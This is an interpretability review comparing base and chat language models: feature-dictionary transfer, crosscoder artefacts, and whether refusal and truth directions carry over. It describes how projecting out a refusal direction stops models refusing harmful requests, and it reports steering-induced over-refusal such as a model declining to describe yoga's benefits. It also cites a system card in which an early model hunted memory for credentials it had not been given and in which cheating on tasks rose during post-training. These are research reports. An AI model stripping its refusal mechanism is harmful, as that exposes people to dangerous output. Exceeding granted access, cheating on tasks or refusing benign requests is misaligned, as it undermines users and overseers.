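Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this, in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each at a middle layer of Mistral-7B, one on the base version and one on the instruct version. They then tried both dictionaries in both models on text from the Pile, a large public collection.

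| Dictionary | Model | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Variance explained | Features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Base | Chat | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Base | Base | 98.71% | 0.12 | 68.1% | 95 |
| Chat | Base | 96.82% | 0.28 | 52.6% | 72 |

The base dictionary recovers almost as much loss in the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary does, but a high score on this measure is easy to get. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so a dictionary that added 0.5 to the loss would still score 94%. The gap is clearer in variance explained, where the base dictionary did worse than the chat model's own despite using more features per token.

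The dictionaries' reconstruction error also matters more on text that chat models write. On Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary recovered 97.4% of the loss and the chat dictionary 97.7%. But the model's normal loss on those answers was only 0.16, and splicing in either dictionary roughly tripled it. Both dictionaries therefore miss a good deal of what the model uses to write its answers, and the missing part could include features that matter for refusal.

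Kissane and colleagues report two failures. The figures above leave out a small group of tokens, under 1% of the total, with enormous activations. Most are newlines or the marker that begins a text. With these tokens included, the variance that the base dictionary explained in the chat model fell to 32%. Further training on only 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original dictionary, brought it back to 65%.

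The other failure was Gemma v1 2B, where the base dictionary recovered only about 25% of the chat model's loss. Fine-tuning had made unusually large changes to that model's weights. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same contrast in other fine-tuned models. A version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics had an average activation cosine of 0.96 with its base, and the base dictionary still worked reasonably well. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on Python code, the cosine was 0.67 and the dictionary did much worse. That Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned before the Python training, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from its base.

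Whether a dictionary transfers therefore depends on how much the successor model differs from the original. When it transfers without a fitted map between the models, that is evidence that they share axes. Chen and colleagues also transferred dictionaries between models of different sizes, but they needed an affine map.

### Old features that fire on new inputs

Kissane and colleagues took successful transfer as a sign that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. They argue that the chat model keeps the base model's features but activates them on different inputs or more strongly, a change they call feature drift.

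Researchers trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and changed the text and the model separately. Switching from web text to chat conversations in the base model increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the total 7–8% increase therefore came from unfamiliar text rather than fine-tuning. The increase was very small for the Qwen dictionaries, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data already contained many conversations.

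To look for drift, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through each pair of models and kept the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was below 0.9. These were 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share about 18 to 67 of them.

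This result shows that the active features differ, but it probably overstates how much fine-tuning reorganised them, because the tokens compared were the ones that had changed most. A TopK dictionary also has a sharp cut-off, so a feature ranked 99th can drop out after a tiny change. A useful control would be to add random noise to the base activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, and count how many active features change.

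Some of the change may also lie outside the base dictionary. On the selected tokens, the squared error in reconstructing the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations. An error of that size could include new directions that the dictionary cannot express.

#### A test on refusal

Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Galichin and colleagues asked whether the base model's features could account for refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For both the chat model and the base model, they collected activations just before the answer begins and used them to rank the base dictionary's features by how much more each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only five features appeared in the top 64 of both rankings.

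Next they tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the features on each list. The result had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction for the chat list and 0.34 for the base list. The best weighted sum of 64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.17, so both lists contain something relevant.

The causal check removed each rebuilt vector from the chat model's activations while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat-list vector cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the base-list vector left about 70% of responses safe. In the reverse test, adding the chat-list vector made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base-list vector made it refuse fewer than 5%.

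The result for the chat list shows that directions from a dictionary trained only on the base model can be enough to switch off refusal in the chat model. This is impressive because a vector with a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction accounts for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length.

The contrast between the lists is harder to interpret. The chat-list vector controlled refusal well only once it used 32 features, when its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.44. The base-list vector never reached that cosine, so it may have failed because of its larger angle rather than the choice of features. The prompts also differed in format because base models have no chat template, which could explain some of the difference between the lists. The experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses old features for refusal, but about three-quarters of the refusal direction's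 squared length is unexplained and could be new.

### Small changes in angle, larger changes in features

Dictionaries can also reveal changes that raw cosines conceal. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, from May 2026, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared the activations before and after. Its starting point was the instruction-tuned version, so it compares a chat model with its successors, not with its base. The features came from a fixed dictionary of 262,144 directions, trained on the starting model. These are the cosines after 2,000 training examples:

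| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

On all four tasks, including tool use, the feature cosines fell further than the raw cosines, to as low as 0.557. Some of that difference is real change. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of their length, and large, stable coordinates can keep the cosine high even when other coordinates change more.

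But feature scores can also exaggerate a change. The dictionary sets any score below a threshold to zero, so if the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 is recorded as a drop to 0. Without testing random noise of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 1 to 0.557 reflects a change in what the model represents.

The paper also concludes that safety training, unlike training on the other tasks, mostly disrupts early layers. After training on refusals, it counts 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas the other tasks gave equal numbers at both layers or more at layer 22. However, its procedure picks ten features for each direction of change that stands out statistically. The conclusion therefore rests on three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22 in a single training run, which is thin evidence that safety training is unusual.

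### One dictionary for both models

A dictionary trained on one model will describe the other less well, and it has no entries for features that are new in the other model. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn a single dictionary from both models. They are now a common tool for model diffing, the study of what changed between two checkpoints.

Training a crosscoder starts with running the same text through both models and taking the two activations at the same token and layer. An encoder reads both and gives each feature $j$ a single score, $f_j$. Each feature has two directions, though, one for each model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild the two activations:

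$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Training reduces both errors while keeping the number or size of the scores small. If a feature is useful only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero, since it does nothing there. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

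$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, near 0 as base-only, and near 0.5 as shared. In the first crosscoders, the features fell into three distinct groups, which seemed to show directly what fine-tuning had added, removed and kept.

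### Features that only looked new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that much of this inventory was wrong. The early crosscoders used an L1 penalty on $f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$, which can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

One is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ in a model's activations and the crosscoder rebuilds it at strength $c$. For that concept, training minimises

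$$(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is $c = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and let the concept have strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds it at 2.5 in the chat model and leaves it out of the base model altogether. The concept now looks chat-only, although fine-tuning merely made it stronger.

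Decoupling can also make a shared concept look specific to one model. The crosscoder can represent a concept that is identical in both models with either one shared feature or a pair of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that always fire together. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

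Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the L1 penalty and instead keeps only the highest-scoring features across a batch of text, so that an average of $k$ remain per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak but useful base direction to zero, and a duplicated concept takes up a limited place that another feature could use.

They also devised a test for false chat-only features. For each feature, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations. They do this separately for the part of those activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. If the concept is really absent from the base model, the multiple should be small compared with the one for the chat model.

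Minder and colleagues applied this test to crosscoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer, but most of those passed. Models from the Llama 3 family showed a similar pattern.

### What remains specific to the chat model

Several of the surviving features relate to refusal. One fires strongly on a request for bomb-building instructions and not at all on a hostile remark about French people; another does the reverse. Chat training seems to produce several refusal features with different triggers, even though a single direction can control refusal as a whole. Other surviving features respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or specifies how long the answer should be.

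About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on chat-template tokens, so some may represent little more than familiarity with the template. But the template positions matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on its own activations at those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features at every token.

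That second experiment is also the best evidence that the features affect the chat model's predictions. The researchers took the base model's activations, added selected features in their chat directions, and fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the unmodified chat model's. Over the first few tokens of the answer, the half of the selected BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better, so ranking by $\Delta$ was useless there.

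All the BatchTopK features together closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did rebuild. A list of features from this method therefore leaves out much of the difference between the models.

Fine-tuning did not necessarily create a "chat-only" feature from scratch, either. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, because both models share the score $f_j$. Suppose the base model has a direction that is active in written apologies, and fine-tuning makes it active on harmful requests too. On a harmful request, the direction is then active in the chat model but not in the base model. A shared feature can't represent that, because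 its single score would have to be both positive and zero. The crosscoder needs a feature whose base direction has length zero, so the old direction appears as chat-only.

So the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues describe and the drifting features that Galichin and colleagues describe could be the same phenomenon, measured in two ways. Researchers could test this by checking whether each chat-only direction already has a close match in a dictionary trained on the base model alone.

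### When crosscoders miss the change

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and overstate how much the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) looks at narrow fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour only in a small range of situations. A feature that fires on one token in ten thousand and halves the error there lowers the average error by only about 0.005%. Because a crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, training tends to favour common, shared ones and miss the change altogether. This is a serious problem for safety work because a short fine-tuning run that weakens refusals may be such a narrow change. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the training loss that rewards capturing the difference between the two models, and stops the shared features from absorbing that difference.

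An earlier remedy, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses as a baseline, reserves 10% of the dictionary for features that must have the same direction in both models. These shared features can fire more often than the others, so they represent what the models have in common and leave the remaining features to represent differences.

The bias towards shared features also appears when the two models differ a lot. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. It found no clear division into three groups and concluded that the standard training objective overestimates how many features such models share.

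The proportion of features that two models share therefore depends partly on how the researcher trained the crosscoder. Another approach avoids sorting features into groups. According to *DriftScope* (Laria et al., 2026), Bricken and colleagues fine-tune an existing dictionary on the later model and track how far each feature rotates or weakens.

### The same feature can have a different effect

Even a perfect shared dictionary would not show that two models use a feature for the same purpose. A dictionary only has to rebuild the activations at one layer, and what later layers do with them has no effect on its training. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along a feature's direction $d$, the change in the model's output is roughly

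$$\Delta y \approx \alpha\, J d$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. It depends on all the later layers. Fine-tuning can leave $d$ and the inputs that activate it exactly as they were, and still change $J$. Splicing wouldn't detect this, because the copied activation passes through the chat model's own later layers.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, compares how often the pretrained and final models misbehave when they continue the same transcripts. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became more common during post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. Anthropic had difficulty tracing these changes to particular features because "the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training". It also found no clear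 relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity had changed. A monitor that only tracks whether a "deception" feature is firing more often could therefore give a misleading picture of how the model's behaviour is changing.

Another experiment in the card suggests how such a change might happen. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. When researchers turned down a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model went about the task by ordinary means. When they turned the feature up moderately, the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, and that a strong enough signal triggers refusal. In a base model, which has not learned to refuse, turning the feature up would presumably just make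 risky code more likely.

The card doesn't include figures for how many features changed their effects, or by how much. Anthropic also trained its dictionary on a snapshot from post-training, so its directions may fit earlier checkpoints less well. A push along a slightly wrong direction could have a different effect even if the model used the underlying feature as before. To tell whether the model's use of a feature changed or the direction was a poor fit, researchers would have to find the direction again at each checkpoint and then test its effect.

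## Is the refusal direction already present in the base model?

Refusal is a good test case because a single direction largely controls it in chat models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on other prompts. Projecting it out stopped the models from refusing most of the harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

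Fine-tuning could have created the refusal direction, or it could have attached refusal to a direction the base model already had. The evidence seems to conflict, partly because "present in the base model" has several meanings. It can mean that the chat model's direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model's activations, that it affects whether the base model refuses, or that a researcher could find the same direction using only the base model.

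### The chat direction in base activations

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a chat model's refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless instructions in its base model. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through chat models and their base models, adding a newline after each instruction, and computed the cosine between the activation at that newline and the chat model's refusal direction. In all four pairs of models that they plotted, the cosine was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, and the base and chat curves looked much alike. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

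This is good evidence that the base model has information about harm along the chat model's direction. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the experiment did not intervene on the base model or examine its answers. The direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so part of it may track harmfulness rather than refusal. Chat models represent the two partly separately. The harmfulness part alone could produce the pattern, even in a base model that never refused anything. At the time, Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models don't refuse.

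### Base models already refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests even before they are fine-tuned for chat. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

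With a refusal direction added, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, projecting the chat model's refusal direction out of the base model's activations almost eliminated its refusals, so that direction already has a causal role in refusal in these two base models. This is the strongest evidence that the direction is present in the base model, because removing a direction is less likely to stop refusals by accident than adding one is to cause them.

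Fine-tuning seems to have changed more in LLaMA 1 7B than in the other two families. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding Vicuna's direction to the base model produced more refusals. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says that it doesn't understand or can't help. Projecting out the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, projecting out Vicuna's direction stopped refusals, but projecting out the base model's direction did not.

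#### Refusal rates depend on the prompt

The 48% figure depends on the prompt, because a small change in the prompt can suggest a different kind of document for the model to continue. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the official chat template, so Kissane and colleagues altered the template slightly. They advise against reading much into the exact rates.

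Whether a base model refuses can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed those tokens for the base version of Olmo-3-7B and let the model write the rest, using the 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests in XSTest. Answers that opened with "I'm sorry" tended to become refusals whether or not the request was safe, even for a question about stopping a Python process. Two other openings contained the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of the unsafe requests with one and 42.4% with the other.

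#### Counting refusals by keyword

Arditi et al., Kissane et al. and Du et al. all count refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This works fairly well for chat models, whose refusals are formulaic, but it misses refusals that use other wording, as a base model's may. It can also count answers that aren't refusals. Du et al.'s list includes "I don't", so an answer that began "I don't understand the question" would count as a refusal. LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals could easily inflate its score in this way.

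Strong interventions are another source of error because they can break the model's output. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, describe a fine-tuned Llama model that only repeated the word "I" under strong steering. They warn that phrase matching may count such output as refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared phrase matching with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier for harmful content, on 250 harmless prompts. For the base version of Gemma 2 9B, phrase matching found refusals in 0.4% of answers, while the classifier flagged 3.2%. They suggest that phrase matching misses refusals that a base model words in its own way. That is plausible, but the comparison is poor evidence for it, because LlamaGuard-3 detects harmful text and a polite refusal is not harmful. For a fine-tuned version of the same model, the classifier flagged 0% of answers, while phrase matching found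 refusals in 36%. The 3.2% flagged for the base model may therefore be harmful answers rather than refusals.

A classifier trained to recognise refusals, such as WildGuard, which Wang and colleagues used, is a better check than keyword matching. Kissane and colleagues also read completions by hand, so keyword errors probably don't explain their main result. But a gap of a few percentage points between two base models means little.

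### Chatbot refusals in the pretraining data

LLaMA 1's developers collected its web data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came later and may have learned from web pages that quote ChatGPT's refusals. If so, their pretraining already included a little refusal training, and the chat model's refusal direction would work in the base model because both stages of training used the same kind of text.

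A reader of the post by Kissane and colleagues suspected that some "base" models had received safety training before their release. In reply, the team tested Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020. The model refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, though many of these refusals were incompetent.

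Text from before the chatbot era is therefore enough to produce some refusals. It is less clear whether a single direction controls them. Kissane and colleagues tried projection in only one model trained on such text, LLaMA 1, and it failed. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its age may not be the reason.

Other experiments show that pretraining text can change how a base model responds to harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models pretrained on text with added reflections about safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% on two versions trained with reflections.

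Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B's hidden states for its own answers with those for documents from its training data. When an answer opened with "I'm sorry", its hidden states moved closer to those for refusal text. This is only a correlation, but they tested the cause for mathematics. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of pretraining, where "okay" usually opened worked reasoning. After training on the edited data, the model solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems when its answer began with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% after training on the original data. An opening phrase can evidently acquire its effect from the documents in which it appears, and "I'm sorry" probably did too.

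A refusal direction found in a recent base model may therefore come from other chatbots' safety training, which would make it much weaker evidence that refusal arises naturally from human text. The source may not matter to a developer, since fine-tuning starts from whatever the base model contains.

### The base model's own direction is different

Du and colleagues found evidence that the refusal direction is not already present in the base model. They computed the direction separately in the base, Instruct and supervised-only versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the other two.

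They then tested each direction's causal effect on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of answers that phrase matching counted as refusals.

| Model | Test | No intervention | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Removed, harmful requests | 0.21 | 0.17 | – |
| Supervised only | Removed, harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Instruct | Removed, harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
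| Base | Added, harmless requests | 0.01 | 0.59 | – |
| Supervised only | Added, harmless requests | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | Added, harmless requests | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction nearly eliminated refusal, while removing the base model's direction from it left refusal almost intact. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has "limited forward transferability".

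The rest of the table complicates this. Adding the base direction made the supervised-only model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised-only model may be more inclined to refuse, and that the Instruct model's preference training may have reduced this tendency. The two models' different training data could explain the gap equally well. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

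Removing the base direction also had little effect in the base model, where refusal fell only from 0.21 to 0.17. A direction that barely controls refusal in its own model is unlikely to control it in another. The base direction may be a poor estimate of whatever the base model uses to refuse.

In the same experiment, removing the supervised-only model's direction from the Instruct model cut refusal from 0.98 to 0.36, and adding it made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Separate projects fine-tuned the two models from the same base model, yet their directions can partly substitute for each other, which suggests a shared origin. Either both projects built on something already in the base model, or similar training examples pushed both models the same way.

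#### A more precise measurement

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the angle between the base and Instruct refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B with more controls. The cosine was 0.155 (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.162). Two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.012 if activations spread equally in all directions. For random directions that match the activations' actual spread, only 5% of cosines exceeded 0.070. The base and Instruct directions are therefore more similar than expected by chance, but only slightly similar overall.

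Directions computed from separate halves of the 800 prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99 in both models, so sampling noise does not explain the low cosine between the base and Instruct directions. Over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form, but its cosine with the Instruct direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it was not gradually turning towards the Instruct direction.

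Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training mostly builds refusal from scratch, and contrasts this with directions for moral content, which reached a cosine of 0.999 during pretraining. But the 0.999 compares pretraining checkpoints with one another. The better comparison for the refusal direction's 0.155 is the moral directions' cosine across supervised fine-tuning, which fell to 0.757 but is still much higher.

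The moral directions also come from averages over the tokens of ordinary text, while the refusal directions come from a template token just before the answer. Chat training changes how the model uses that token, so directions for other properties might change just as much at that token. Comparing the direction for an unrelated property at the same token in both models would show how much of the change is specific to refusal.

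#### Different training, different directions

The refusal direction varies with the method of fine-tuning, which suggests that it is not simply carried over from the base model. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with reasoning about safety, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain examples and preference pairs were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning examples, though their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's later layers. Preference training used a somewhat different set of prompts, so the differences may not be due to the method alone.

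Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared the released checkpoints of the much smaller OLMo-2 1B. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and removing its own refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the model refused nearly all of them, and its direction had a causal effect. The direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's through the later stages, so most of its change happened during supervised fine-tuning.

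The result of removing the direction from the base model is less informative than it looks, because the model hardly ever refuses and its refusal rate has little room to fall. Adding the direction would be a fairer test. In Llama's base model, Du and colleagues found that adding the base direction had a large effect and removing it had almost none.

### Why transfer is asymmetric

Kissane and colleagues mainly tested backward transfer, from chat to base, while Du and colleagues tested forward transfer, from base to chat. Two model families appear in both studies, but different results for them would conflict only if both kinds of transfer should give the same answer. The table combines the two studies' results, including Du and colleagues' refusal scores where available.

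| Family | Chat direction added to base | Chat direction removed from base | Base direction added to chat | Base direction removed from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | More refusals | Refusals nearly vanish | 0.03 → 0.27 | 0.85 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | More refusals | Refusals nearly vanish | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.98 → 0.87 |
| LLaMA 1 7B | More refusals | Little effect | – | Little effect |
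| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.98 → 0.95 |

Backward transfer clearly works better, but not in every case. In Qwen, removing the base direction cut the chat model's refusals from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as low as removing the chat model's own direction did (0.04). Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure of forward transfer, but that is fair only for the test that adds the direction.

Differences in method explain some of the asymmetry. Kissane and colleagues multiplied the direction by a tunable strength, whereas Du and colleagues added it at its original length. If the base model's direction is shorter, adding it changes the chat model's activations less. A difference in length can't explain the projection results, because projection ignores length.

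Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position separately for each model, so the positions also differed in some cases. For Llama, it was the last token of the prompt in the Instruct version and the fourth from the end in the base version. The base prompt ended with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so the fourth token from the end was probably the last token of the request. The base direction may therefore represent the harm in the request, while the Instruct direction may represent the coming refusal. For Gemma, however, forward transfer failed even though both directions came from the same layer and the last token.

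#### A shared mechanism can look like two

A low cosine and failed forward transfer are compatible with both models using exactly the same direction to refuse. Suppose each model refuses when the value along a direction $u$ is high enough. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject and phrasing, along an orthogonal direction $w$. At the token where researchers measure, the base model has a weak signal along $u$ and plenty of information about the subject. The chat model has learned to produce a strong refusal signal there and little else. The differences of means are then

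$$r_{\text{base}} = u + 10w, \qquad r_{\text{chat}} = 10u$$

and their cosine is $10/(10\sqrt{101})$, or about 0.10.

Adding $r_{\text{chat}}$ to the base model raises the value along $u$ by 10, ten times as much as a harmful request does, so the base model refuses. Projecting $r_{\text{chat}}$ out removes $u$ entirely, and the refusals stop. In the chat model, adding $r_{\text{base}}$ raises the value along $u$ by only 1, compared with 10 for a harmful request, so if the cut-off is 5, the chat model still complies with harmless requests. Projecting $r_{\text{base}}$ out of a harmful request lowers the value along $u$ from 10 to 9.9, and the chat model still refuses.

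This reproduces the pattern for Gemma. It also shows why reliable estimates don't settle the question. The two sets of prompts always differ in subject matter, so $w$ appears in both halves of the data. A lower cut-off in the supervised-only Llama model could also explain why adding the base direction worked in that model but not in the Instruct version.

For the opposite case, suppose fine-tuning builds a new refusal direction $n$, orthogonal to the other two, and the chat model's difference of means is $10n + u$. Adding this vector to the base model still raises the value along $u$ by 1, which is enough to make it refuse. But projecting the vector out lowers a harmful request's value along $u$ only from 1 to 0.99, so the base model still refuses. Kissane and colleagues found this behavior in LLaMA 1.

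The best way to tell whether a chat model reuses a direction from its base model or learns a new one is to remove the chat model's refusal direction from the base model. By that test, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 reuse a direction from the base model, and LLaMA 1 probably does not. Galichin and colleagues switched off refusal in a smaller Gemma chat model with a sum of feature-dictionary directions learned from its base model, which gives some support for reuse in the Gemma family. For Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3, the low cosine similarities are consistent with either reuse or a new direction.

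The pattern that Arditi and colleagues found in base activations is compatible with either explanation. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts have a separation of 10 along the base model's own direction. By the round-cloud formula from earlier, their separation along a chat direction with a cosine of 0.155 to it would be 1.55, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The prompts can therefore separate quite clearly along a chat direction in the base model even if that direction is nearly orthogonal to the one researchers would derive from the base model itself.

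Researchers could better isolate the base model's refusal direction by comparing harmful requests it refuses with harmful requests on the same subjects that it answers. Base models that refuse about half of harmful requests, such as LLaMA 1, would provide plenty of both. Matching the subjects would cancel most of the difference in subject matter, leaving a direction closer to whatever the base model uses to refuse. If that direction had a high cosine similarity with the chat model's, and removing it stopped the chat model from refusing, the low cosines reported so far would mostly be due to the choice of prompts.

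## Do directions for truth, persona and other properties carry over?

Safety training deliberately changes when a model refuses, so it could plausibly change the refusal direction too. There is less reason to expect fine-tuning to change how a model represents, for example, whether a sentence is true. Du and colleagues found very different refusal directions in the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but when they ran similar tests for truthfulness on the same models, they found that the directions were alike.

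### Truthfulness

The researchers used six sets of short true and false statements, on subjects such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. To test a probe on one set, they computed the difference of means between true and false statements from the other five, at the last token in layer 12, and used it as the probe's weights. The probe therefore had to work on an unfamiliar subject. They then applied the base model's probe, without refitting it, to the fine-tuned models. These are some of the accuracies for the Instruct version:

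| Test set | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

Across all six sets and both fine-tuned models, the base probe scored at most 2.3 points below the fine-tuned model's own probe, and it scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons. On the cities set, it worked much better on the Instruct model than on the base model. Fine-tuning may have moved true and false statements further apart along the base probe's direction, or it may only have shifted their scores so that the probe's cut-off separates them better.

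The base direction also has nearly the same causal effect after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues gave each model four labelled examples and a final statement, followed by "This statement is:". They added the truth direction when the statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. For false statements, they measured the effect as

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and $\tilde P$ is the same difference afterwards. If steering raises the difference from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect is 0.9, and a complete reversal to "TRUE" would score 1. In the Instruct model, the effects ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with its own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base direction. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on any set.

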